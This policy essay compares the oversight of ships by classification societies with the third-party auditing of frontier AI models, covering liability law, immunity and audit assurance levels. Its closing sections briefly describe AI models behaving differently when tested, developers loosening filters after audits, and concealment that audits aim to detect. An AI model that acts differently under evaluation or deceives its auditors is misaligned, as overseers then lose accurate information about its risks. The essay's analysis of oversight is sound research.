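The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to this programme, and an FAA office of around 45 people supervised them.

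Boeing gave the aircraft new software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn how much had changed. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In a 2020 investigation report, the US House transportation committee criticised Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for inadequate oversight. The committee also reported a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure.

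That pressure is a conflict of interest, since Boeing paid these people and set their deadlines. The capture of expertise is a separate problem, because even if they had all felt free to speak, the FAA would still have relied on Boeing to tell it which changes mattered. Congress passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA more say over who could do this work and penalised managers who interfered with those doing it. The law kept the delegation because the FAA still had nobody to replace Boeing's engineers.

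Ship surveyors are more independent than this because they work for the classification society rather than the shipyard. Frontier AI is closer to Boeing's position, because most people who know a new model well work for the company that trained it.

### How port inspectors score the societies

Port state control is the main check on both the flag state and the classification society, because its inspectors answer to neither. The Paris MoU on port state control has 27 active members, including Norway and Canada, and publishes a score for each society.

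Under the Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)*, inspectors can hold the society responsible only for defects covered by a certificate that it issued or endorsed, and only if it carried out the last survey. Suppose inspectors in Rotterdam detain the Greek owner's bulk carrier. Accidental damage would not count against DNV, but a badly corroded frame would, unless the corrosion had clearly developed since DNV's last survey. A broken fire door would count if DNV had surveyed the ship within the past 90 days, or if the fault was clearly already there at that survey.

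The Paris MoU then compares each society's total over three years with a yardstick of 2% of inspections, allowing for chance. Following the formula in the Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026), a society with N inspections is rated low if the number of detentions attributed to it exceeds

0.02N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98)

The Bulgarian Register had 273 inspections. A 2% detention rate would give 5.5 detentions, and the allowance for chance raises the limit to about 10. Inspectors attributed 11 detentions to the register, so its rating is low. The limit for a high rating is the expected number minus the allowance, which here is one detention. To rank the societies more finely, the Paris MoU repeats the calculation, moving the 2% rate one percentage point at a time, and counts the steps.

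The Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) rates the performance of 11 societies as high, 18 as medium and two as low. It also rates a group of unnamed others as low. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions attributed to it | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
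| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| ClassNK | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| Croatian Register | 220 | 1 | 0.45% | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Others | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | Low |

In 2025, inspectors attributed detentions to classification societies in 0.43% of cases, up from 0.42% the year before. The Paris MoU says that the number of serious defects for which it held societies responsible remains high, and that the quality of some societies has measurably declined.

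The ratings are unreliable for small societies. Intermaritime Certification Services earned a high rating with no detentions in 78 inspections, but a society with a true detention rate of 2% would have about a one in five chance of a clean record over that many inspections. The Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2022-2024* (2025) rated the International Register of Shipping low, with 12 detentions. A year later its rating rose to medium, with seven detentions.

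The method will change on 6 July 2027. According to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, inspectors will link each serious defect to a certificate instead of judging whether the society was at fault, and the detention will count against whichever society issued or endorsed that certificate. A society will rate high if its detention rate is better than the average, and low if it is at least twice the average. This removes an opportunity for lenient judgements, but a society can also be marked down for a fire door that broke after its surveyor left. And because societies will be compared with the average rather than a fixed standard, the ratings could stay the same if every society got worse by the same amount.

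### What detention rates can't show

Ships classed by IACS members generally do better at inspections. Marine Link's *INTERCARGO Members Perform Well on Deficiencies* (2023) reports an average of 1.69 deficiencies per inspection for bulk carriers with IACS class, compared with 4.31 for those without.

It is harder to say whether better surveys cause the difference. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* used six years of data on 7,500 ships and found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change both flag and society. The worst ships may therefore gather in certain societies, however good those societies' surveys are. Suppose two societies each miss half of all dangerous defects, but 2% of the ships applying to one are dangerous and 8% of those applying to the other. The second will have four times the detention rate,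 even though its surveyors are just as good.

Where a ship is inspected also matters. *A global view on port state control* analysed 183,819 inspections from 1999 to 2004 and concluded that the chance of detention varied with the port state and how its inspectors treated deficiencies, and not necessarily with the ship's age, flag or class. The Polish Register, for example, rates high in Europe but only medium in the Tokyo MoU's *Performance of Recognized Organization*, which covers the Asia-Pacific region and a period one year earlier.

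Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos (2026), in *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance*, likewise report that the link between IACS class and detention varies by region and type of ship. They also find that detentions rise when freight rates are high, perhaps because owners put off repairs to keep their ships earning. A society's score could then worsen in a boom even if its surveyors worked as before. But their data are monthly totals, which cannot show what individual owners did.

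Inspectors also use a society's past score to help choose which ships to board. They still miss many dangerous ships. TradeWinds reports a study in which more than 70% of ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. Some substandard ships sail along European coasts without entering a port.

The scores therefore work well for identifying societies that pass obviously bad ships, but poorly for ranking the respectable societies. They also can't be used to detect a captured rule, because inspectors check ships against the rules in force. If those rules allow steel that is too thin, a ship built with it passes and the society keeps its high rating.

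### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

Frontier AI developers write the safety frameworks that outsiders audit them against. This gives developers more control over the standard than shipyards have, because certifiers write most of the technical rules in shipping.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company implements it are enough to deal with the risks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

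Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test of dangerous biology. The developer expects its next model to score 85%, so it raises the threshold to 90% before training finishes. A compliance reviewer would find nothing wrong, but an adequacy reviewer would ask what evidence supports 90% and whether the test measures the ability to make a weapon. Compliance reviews are still useful because a company can also break its own promises.

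The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges that prescribed standards for outside assessments do not yet exist. Its report describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders check the developer's work within the developer's own framework, and "robustness" assessments, in which they use their own methods. A confirmatory assessor can still question whether a biology test measures dangerous skills or general knowledge, so this kind of assessment can partly address whether the framework is adequate. But under the practices the forum describes, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look.

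*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards which are merely industry practice are especially open to capture. It proposes a permanent board that would include governments and the public as well as developers and auditors. The board would keep audit standards up to date and examine how companies build models as well as the finished product. The paper uses aviation as one of its examples of good practice, but the 737 MAX shows how aviation's overseer came to depend on a manufacturer. The board would need members who understand frontier models but don't owe their careers to the companies that train those models.

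Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would judge adequacy, but the under secretary would approve their tests and methods. A developer that wanted easier standards would therefore have a reason to lobby the under secretary.

Standards can also shut out newcomers. If developers shared their test methods only with a few favoured assessors, a Norwegian firm would face much the same obstacle as classification societies outside IACS did before 2009. Requiring developers to publish their methods, except for details that would help an attacker, would make it easier for firms from smaller states to compete.

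### Shared staff and data centres

Assessors recruit from developers because that is where people learn how frontier models work. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Miles Brundage of AVERI both used to work at OpenAI. Such hires can make an assessor better, since former employees know where problems are likely to be, and both organisations have pressed developers for more openness. The danger is greater when evaluators move to developers. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even if the evaluator's employer takes no money from any developer. Waiting periods before such moves would help, but they would make it harder for a small certifier to hire.

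Developers can also gain influence over the tests. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing. They argue that a company's access to such material can make the results unreliable even if the company never trains on it.

The governments of smaller states may also want a leading developer to invest in their countries. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reports that OpenAI announced a large data centre, Stargate Norway, whose backers include the Norwegian conglomerate Aker. It also describes technology companies leaving the country and business groups warning against over-regulation. Yet Norway doesn't look captured so far, since the government pressed ahead with adopting the EU's AI Act and 70% of Norwegians in one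 survey wanted strict rules.

A data centre gives a developer less lasting influence over a government than a fleet gives a shipowner, because an owner can move ships from Liberia's register to Panama's fairly easily, but a developer cannot move a finished data centre from Norway to Sweden. The host government is therefore most open to pressure while it is competing for the investment or hoping for an extension. If a Norwegian certifier refused the investor a certificate during that time, a minister might put pressure on the officials who oversee the certifier. It would be safer if the ministry that tries to attract data centres had no role in supervising AI certifiers.

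### What could play the part of port inspection

Port inspectors are useful because they can board a ship without its classification society's permission, detain it and publish results that name the society. AI has some similar checks. Anyone with an account can test a released model's safeguards, and the European Commission can evaluate a model or restrict its sale, much as a port can inspect a ship or refuse it entry. But nobody collects the failures that these tests uncover and attributes them to the certifier that approved the model.

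No member of the Paris MoU could police world shipping alone, but shipowners need European ports, so the members' joint inspection records matter even to owners in Asia. A similar group of smaller states could test the AI models on sale in their markets, share the results and publish each certifier's record. The group would still miss models that a developer uses only internally, just as port inspectors miss ships that never call at their ports.

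It would also have very few cases to count. The Paris MoU doesn't score a society with fewer than 60 inspections in three years. If six developers each had two models certified a year, there would be only 36 certificates in that time, even if a single firm issued them all. Repeated tests of the same model would add little independent evidence, since the same weak safeguard would fail each time. The group would probably learn more about a certifier by investigating each serious failure in detail, as the French commission did with the Erika, than by calculating a failure rate.

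## What a certifier loses when it is wrong

A court can make a careless certifier pay damages even if its clients don't hold the mistake against it. Courts have rarely held classification societies liable, and a bill before the US Congress would largely stop them from doing so with AI certifiers.

Suppose the Greek owner's bulk carrier sinks because DNV's surveyor overlooked a corroded frame. The owner hired DNV and can sue it for breach of contract. The cargo owners and the crew's families have no contract with DNV, so they would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and usually show that DNV owed them a duty of care. DNV might claim immunity against any of them for the work it did for Liberia, because one state's courts generally do not judge another state's public acts.

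### The argument that liability makes certifiers careful

De Bruyne sets out the case for liability as a deterrent, which runs as follows.

1. A classification society weighs costs and benefits when it decides how carefully to work.
2. Other people, such as sailors and cargo owners, bear most of the cost of a bad certificate.
3. If courts make the society pay for the harm its carelessness causes, it has to count that harm among its own costs.
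4. It will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it can expect to prevent.
5. Its certificates become more accurate.

For example, suppose an extra day of measuring steel costs $10,000 and lowers the chance of a $50 million loss by 0.1 percentage points. The extra day prevents $50,000 of harm on average. A classification society that would have to pay for the loss has a reason to do the measuring, while one that would not can save $10,000 by skipping it.

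Premise 1 is open to doubt, and De Bruyne acknowledges several studies in which tort law changed behaviour less than the theory predicts. He expects tort law to work better on classification societies than on drivers, who already avoid crashes for their own safety. His best evidence is Zabinski and Black's finding that preventable harm to hospital patients rose in American states that capped malpractice damages. But hospitals face claims regularly, while a certifier of frontier AI might go for decades without one, so its managers could easily ignore the risk of a lawsuit.

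De Bruyne's main concern is premise 3. A society that certifies ships for a flag state as well as for their owners may avoid paying damages, because courts hesitate to impose a duty of care on a body that serves the public, and because the society can claim the state's immunity. He concludes that this dual role weakens deterrence. In the short term, he suggests restricting immunity by law or making societies prove they were careful. In the longer term, flag states could pay for the public work themselves, or societies could be required to choose between the two roles.

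### A shipowner who sued its own certifier

In 1984 a company called Sundance had a Swedish yard convert a car ferry into a cruise ship for more than 700 passengers. Sundance paid ABS $85,000 to class the ship and to issue safety certificates for the Bahamas, the ship's flag state. About two weeks after ABS issued the certificates, the *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia. The ship could stay afloat with any two of its thirteen watertight compartments flooded, and at first only two flooded. But the water spread through two holes in a bulkhead and through waste pipes that had no valves, and the ship sank at a nearby pier, though nobody died. ABS had not reported either fault.

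Sundance sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) for $264 million, including punitive damages, and lost. In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that a shipowner cannot treat a class certificate as a guarantee that its own ship is sound. The court reasoned that nobody could have intended such a small fee to cover such a large risk, and that the industry could not survive on those terms. More importantly, Sundance controlled the conversion and had to provide a seaworthy ship, a duty it could not pass on to anyone else. The court compared Sundance to a driver who causes a crash and then sues the licensing office for giving him a licence.

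The claim against ABS was about 3,100 times its fee. In the last paragraph of its opinion, the court put the ratio at 700, which would fit a claim of about $60 million, but it did not explain the difference.

The argument from the fee is weaker than it looks, because classification societies would charge more if they had to bear the risk. The argument from control is stronger, and it would apply equally to an AI developer that built a dangerous model and then blamed the certifier for missing the danger. A client's right to sue does little to deter lenient assessments anyway, because a client that wanted one is unlikely to sue over it.

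The court distinguished Sundance from an outsider who relies on a certificate and suffers harm. It cited an old New York case that let a buyer of beans sue the weigher the seller had hired.

### Cargo owners and coastal states

Outsiders have not done much better. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a bulk carrier taking lead and zinc from South America to Europe, developed cracks in its hull. A ClassNK surveyor examined the ship off Puerto Rico and recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The shipowner objected because the crew would have had to unload the cargo first. The surveyor then accepted temporary welding, and the ship sailed on 2 March. The welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank on 9 March.

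The cargo was worth more than $6 million. The law limited the shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage, so the cargo owners settled with the shipowner for about $500,000 and sued ClassNK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, assumed that the surveyor had been careless and had caused the loss, but ruled four to one that ClassNK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

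To decide whether a duty of care exists, English courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Lord Steyn, who gave the majority's reasons, thought a duty would be unfair. In De Bruyne's summary, his policy concerns were that classification societies work for the collective welfare, and that liability would add another layer of insurance and invite claims over every kind of survey.

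Lord Lloyd dissented. He said that the surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship but in practice had absolute control. He also pointed out that hospitals are charities too, and patients can sue them. The court had no evidence of whether societies were already insured or how much additional insurance would cost. When a ClassNK executive doubted that the society could survive such claims, Lord Lloyd was sceptical. He noted that ABS, another non-profit society, had a net income of $11 million in 1990 on revenue of $122 million.

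Judging by those figures, both sides were partly right. A claim like the one against ClassNK would have cost ABS about half a year's net income, which it could have survived. A claim like Sundance's would have cost it more than two years' revenue. A limit on damages would therefore have addressed the fear of ruin while still giving the cargo owners some compensation.

Lord Lloyd would also have limited the duty to cases like this one, where the surveyor knew about the damage and the cargo was already on board, and excluded routine surveys. The same distinction could work for AI. If the certifier in Oslo found that users could get past a model's biological safeguards, advised a delay and then withdrew the advice under pressure, it would be in much the same position as the surveyor in Puerto Rico, but it would not be in that position if it had missed a fault nobody yet knew how to test for.

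Injured people may have a better chance than cargo owners of recovering damages from a certifier. De Bruyne cites *Perrett v Collins*, a 1998 English case in which the court rejected similar policy arguments from a body that inspected light aircraft. But a 2004 Dutch ruling shows another obstacle. A year after a society certified a river vessel with a corroded bottom, the vessel capsized and damaged a dredging installation. The Dutch supreme court held that the inspection rules protected safety in general, not the financial interests of the installation's owner, so the owner recovered nothing from the society or the Dutch state.

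Spain tried to hold ABS liable after the tanker *Prestige* sank off its coast in November 2002 and spilled oil onto its beaches. ABS had classed the ship throughout its working life. Spain conceded that classification societies were exempt from liability for ordinary negligence, but argued that ABS had been reckless, meaning it had disregarded an obvious and unjustifiably high risk. A trial court ruled that ABS did not owe Spain even a duty to avoid recklessness. The Second Circuit left that question open in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012) and rejected the claim because Spain had too little evidence of recklessness.

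Much of Spain's evidence concerned changes that ABS had itself called for after the *Erika* sank:

- ABS proposed having two surveyors at major surveys of older ships. The rule took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the *Prestige*'s last five-yearly survey, which had only one surveyor present at a time. The court held that delay in adopting even a necessary rule is not reckless in itself.
- ABS proposed computer modelling of metal fatigue in older ships, but the other societies did not agree to it. No society then used such modelling in its surveys of existing ships, which counted in ABS's favour.
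- ABS proposed yearly inspections of ballast tanks, but the structural failure began in a tank that could carry either cargo or ballast, which the proposal did not cover.

Spain also alleged that the captain had sent a fax warning of serious problems three months before the ship sank. The fax was addressed to an ABS subsidiary, and Spain had no evidence that anyone at ABS itself saw it.

This reasoning would make it hard to sue an AI certifier. If no certifier tests whether models deceive their developers, each can point to the others' practice, and a victim would struggle to prove the risk was obvious. But the ruling should reassure certifiers that want to propose stricter tests, because the proposal alone would not prove their earlier work was reckless.

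### Immunity borrowed from the flag state

Bahamian law also protected ABS in the *Sundancer* case. It gives people and companies immunity for what they do in good faith under the country's shipping act. The Second Circuit applied that law because Sundance had chosen to register its ship in the Bahamas. The immunity covered the safety certificates ABS issued for the Bahamian government, but not the class certificate, which it issued privately.

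Three French courts considered whether RINA had similar protection after the *Erika* spill, and De Bruyne traces how their reasoning changed. In 2008 the trial court in Paris rejected immunity because RINA had inspected the ship in the owner's interest. In 2010 the appeal court held instead that issuing statutory certificates for Malta was an exercise of public power, and suggested that even class certificates might qualify, since international safety conventions refer to class rules. But it also held that RINA had given up its immunity by taking part in the trial.

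In 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, agreed that RINA had given up any immunity, so it didn't decide whether a classification society could have it. It largely upheld the appeal court's judgment, leaving RINA guilty of a pollution offence and liable, with others, for about €200 million in damages. On the appeal court's reasoning, RINA might have paid nothing if it had claimed immunity from the start and refused to argue the rest of the case.

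Classification societies now have less scope to claim immunity in the European Union. Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* describes a case over the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, a Panamanian-flagged ship that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA, which is based in Genoa, had classed and certified the ship. In 2012 a Genoa court accepted RINA's claim to immunity in a $132 million suit by an association of victims' families. When survivors and relatives brought another case there, the court asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

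The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020) that the victims could sue in Italy, and that RINA could claim immunity only to the extent that it was exercising Panama's public powers. To qualify, the society must have used powers that go beyond the ordinary law between private parties. Working on a state's behalf or serving a public purpose is not enough, as the legal blog Conflict of Laws explains. The court did not decide whether RINA had been careless.

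De Bruyne wrote before this judgment, which answers part of his objection to relying on tort law, at least in EU courts. The judgment would also make it hard for an American-licensed AI certifier to claim the US government's immunity in those courts. Such a certifier would examine a model and write a report, but only the government could order the developer to suspend the model.

### What EU flag states can recover

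EU law also gives flag states a claim against the societies that work for them. Under Directive 2009/15, a state's agreement with a society must let the state recover money if a court or arbitrator holds the state liable for an accident that the society caused. The state may limit how much it can recover, but only within these terms:

| What the society did | What the state can recover |
|---|---|
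| Caused the loss deliberately or through gross negligence | The society's full share, without a limit |
| Caused injury or death through a negligent or reckless act | The society's share; any limit must be at least €4 million |
| Damaged property through a negligent or reckless act | The society's share; any limit must be at least €2 million |

The minimum for property damage is about 1% of the damages in the *Erika* case. The terms also don't help victims who cannot first win a case against the flag state. De Bruyne adds that the directive doesn't define "reckless" or "gross negligence", although how much a society owes may depend on which one a court finds. Still, it is sensible to make liability unlimited for the worst conduct and limit it for ordinary mistakes, and a government could do the same for AI with much higher limits.

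### The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make a licensed IVO immune under federal and state law from all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materialises.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Proving recklessness, as Spain tried to do against ABS, would not be enough.

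Victims would also have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill and the under secretary's regulations and guidelines could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims could not demand an IVO's internal documents, often the only evidence of what it knew, until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request.

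The exception does not cover property. If an IVO knowingly approved a model with useless safeguards, and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO under American law.

The IVO could still lose its licence, and its immunity would not protect the developer. The clause would also not protect the unlicensed auditors who check each year whether developers follow their own frameworks. It mentions only IVOs that held a licence, so it may not protect their subcontractors. A Norwegian firm that entered the American market as a subcontractor could therefore face claims from which the IVO that hired it was immune.

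### Whether anyone would take the work without immunity

The best argument for immunity is that a single catastrophe could cost far more than a certifier will ever earn. Suppose a certifier charges $5 million for an assessment that leads to a $1 billion claim, roughly the bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage. Paying the claim would take the full fees from 200 assessments, or almost 17 years of work at twelve assessments a year.

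Firms with large assets might then refuse the work and leave it to firms with little to lose. Certifiers might also write vaguer reports, since a frank account of their doubts could be used as evidence against them. And they might reject models whose benefits clearly outweighed their risks, because they would pay for the harm without sharing in the benefits. The developer built the model and can change it, so it makes sense for victims to sue the developer first.

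But there is little evidence that certifiers would refuse the work. Lord Lloyd found none in 1995, and RINA is still in business after the *Erika* judgment. A limit on damages would address the fear of ruin, and the law could protect careful certifiers from being sued over honest mistakes while leaving reckless ones liable. The bill goes further than either problem requires. The only liability it removes is for catastrophic harm, which is what IVOs would exist to judge.

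In the earlier invented example, keeping the client was worth $40 million to the certifier, the chance of exposure was 5%, and the lost reputation would cost $300 million. Adding $500 million in damages raises the expected loss from leniency from $15 million to $40 million, so the certifier breaks even. Higher damages would make refusal the better choice. Immunity brings the expected loss back to $15 million.

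| Situation | Damages the certifier expects to pay if exposed | Expected loss from leniency | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $15 million | $25 million |
| Full liability | $500 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Full liability, but the certifier can pay only $100 million | $100 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Full liability, but victims win only one case in four | $125 million | $21.25 million | $18.75 million |

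Full liability therefore works only if victims can win and the certifier can pay. Shipping suggests that the first condition often fails.

Lawsuits can also make exposure more likely, because they reveal internal documents. If the possibility of a lawsuit raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, the expected loss would rise to $30 million even without damages, and to $80 million with damages of $500 million. Immunity would remove this source of information as well as the damages.

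The threat of losing its licence could replace some of the lost deterrence, since a firm that only does verification would lose its whole business. But the under secretary who would have to revoke the licence would also have granted it, and might be slow to admit that the IVO's methods had been inadequate. A victim with a right to sue would not need the under secretary's agreement.

### Compulsory insurance

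A government could instead require developers to carry insurance for harm to other people and let the insurers decide whose assessments to trust. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to find an insurer. The insurer would have its own engineers or a certifier examine the model, and then set a price, demand changes or refuse coverage. If the model caused harm, the insurer would pay the victims up to the limit of the policy.

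The certifier would then have to please the insurer, since an insurer that lost money on a lenient report would look for a stricter certifier. London's underwriters had a similar arrangement with their surveyors.

Oil tankers already work partly this way. Under an international convention, the owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must insure against pollution claims, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Owners are liable up to a limit even if they were not at fault, and a fund that oil importers pay for covers some of the losses above that limit. The *Erika* had this insurance and still sank, so compulsory cover is better at ensuring that victims receive some compensation than at ensuring that ballast tanks are inspected.

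AI would be harder to insure than tankers, because insurers have centuries of shipwreck records and no record of AI catastrophes. A law that required much more cover than today's specialist policies offer might keep models off the market.

Correlated losses are an even bigger problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model, and the model has a 1% chance of failing for all of them at once, the average is still $10 million a year. But the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in a single year, so it needs about fifty times as much capital.

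Governments have dealt with similar risks by dividing them into layers. American nuclear operators buy private insurance for the first layer, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a second. AI developers could do the same, but there are far fewer developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more. An insurer that covered only the first layer would still have little reason to care about the largest losses. But its inspections would help where the same safeguard prevents both small and large losses, as good security around a model does.

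The law would also have to stop developers from meeting the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries.

Requiring the certifier to have insurance would have a different effect. If an insurer paid the whole $500 million and charged strict and lenient certifiers the same premium, victims would get their money, but the certifier's expected loss from leniency would fall back to $15 million. Making the certifier pay the first $100 million itself would raise that expected loss to $20 million. Most of the deterrence would have to come from an insurer that monitored the certifier's work and charged it more for being careless.

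### Collecting from a certifier in another country

Suppose a firm in Oslo certifies an American model's safeguards, and criminals then use the model to attack hospitals in Spain. To collect damages from the firm, the patients would need a court that would hear their case, a law that made the firm liable, and a firm with assets to pay them.

The ruling on RINA helps with the first of these inside the EU. Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law's *Classification societies and limitation* calls it a gateway to EU courts for claimants against societies based in a member state. Courts in EU countries also enforce one another's judgments, and the Lugano Convention extends this to Norway. If the patients won in Spain, they could generally collect in Oslo.

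American victims would find it harder to enforce a judgment against a Norwegian certifier. Norwegian courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only if a treaty requires it or both parties had agreed to use the foreign court. The United States has no such treaty with Norway, and a stranger injured in California would have made no agreement with the certifier. The victim would probably have to sue again in Oslo. Singapore's courts can enforce an American money judgment without a treaty, but generally only if the certifier had been present in the United States or had accepted the court's authority.

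The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers claims under federal and state law, so a court in Oslo that applied Norwegian or Spanish law would not have to respect it. A licensed Norwegian firm could be safe from lawsuits in the United States and still face them at home, where it keeps its money. An American competitor with no assets abroad would run less risk, so the immunity would do more to attract American certifiers than foreign ones.

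A certifier could also benefit from foreign law, as ABS did from the Bahamian statute. A small country that wanted to attract AI certifiers could pass a similar statute, but it could not count on courts elsewhere to apply it. In the *Prestige* case, ABS again asked for Bahamian law, and the Second Circuit applied American law because Spain's allegations concerned decisions at ABS's American headquarters. That choice worked against Spain when it complained that the ABS office in Dubai had failed to support a surveyor in a dispute over the ship's condition. The court answered that nothing connected officials in the United States with the incident. Victims of an AI system could face the same difficulty if the certifier's testers and managers worked in different countries.

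Even victims who won in every court might collect very little. If a court awarded $200 million against a certifier with $20 million of its own and $50 million of insurance, the victims would get at most 35% of the award. A large certifier could also limit how much it stands to lose. DNV, for example, could put its AI work into a small subsidiary, and courts generally do not make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts just because it owns the subsidiary. This would protect DNV's shipping business, but it would also remove much of the reason to think that a large, established certifier has more to lose than a start-up.

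A country that accepts foreign certificates could deal with this in advance by requiring the certifier to accept the authority of local courts, provide a guarantee from its parent company, and keep insurance or a deposit in the country from which victims could claim directly. But a small deposit would do little to deter leniency. In the invented example, if victims could collect at most $50 million, the certifier's expected loss from leniency would be $17.5 million, less than the $40 million the client is worth.

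## Whether an outside certifier can see enough to judge

A certifier that fears lawsuits and can afford to lose a client may still approve a dangerous model because it lacks access or competence. The developer may never have shown it the dangerous part, or the certifier may have examined that part and misunderstood it.

The oil companies' inspections and RINA's survey of the *Erika* were both inadequate. The companies' inspectors never examined the structure of the ballast tanks, and RINA's surveyor saw thinning steel there but did not measure it.

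### Why a model is harder to survey than a hull

A DNV surveyor measuring the steel plates of a bulk carrier knows how thick each plate was when new and how much of that thickness the rules allow it to lose. Steel corrodes slowly, so a measurement is still roughly right six months later, and measuring a plate doesn't change its thickness.

A certifier of frontier models has none of these advantages. There is no settled limit on how much help with hacking a model may give, and some models behave differently when they are tested. The developer can also change the product within days without retraining the model. *Frontier AI auditing* gives examples such as adding a new tool, loosening a filter, or routing some users to a different model. Any of these changes could make a finding misleading, even if it was accurate when the certifier made it.

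The paper calls this problem configuration drift. It is one of four ways an auditor can assess correctly what it examined but still misjudge the company's overall risk. The auditor can also approve the flagship product and miss a riskier model the company uses internally. It can find every component safe when the combination is not, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once other software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. The auditor can also find the public service well protected while thieves can copy the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from a badly guarded server.

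To deal with drift, the paper proposes that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The certifier would need automated monitoring of what the developer is running to know when that happens. Matters that change more slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, need a thorough review only once or twice a year.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

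*Frontier AI auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level before.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
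| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training data and logs; computing records; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; all relevant staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
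| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the company's hardware; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must trust the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, it repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. At AAL-3, it can look into anything, and someone other than the developer pays for the audit. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy people who assume the developer is cheating, as in arms control. The paper suggests the United States and China might need it to verify an AI safety agreement.

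Brundage and his co-authors think that all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

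Ship classification is closest to AAL-2, since surveyors can go anywhere on the ship but check only a sample of its structure. A certificate based on an AAL-1 audit would therefore rest on weaker evidence than a class certificate, although buyers might well treat the two as equivalent.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute has found

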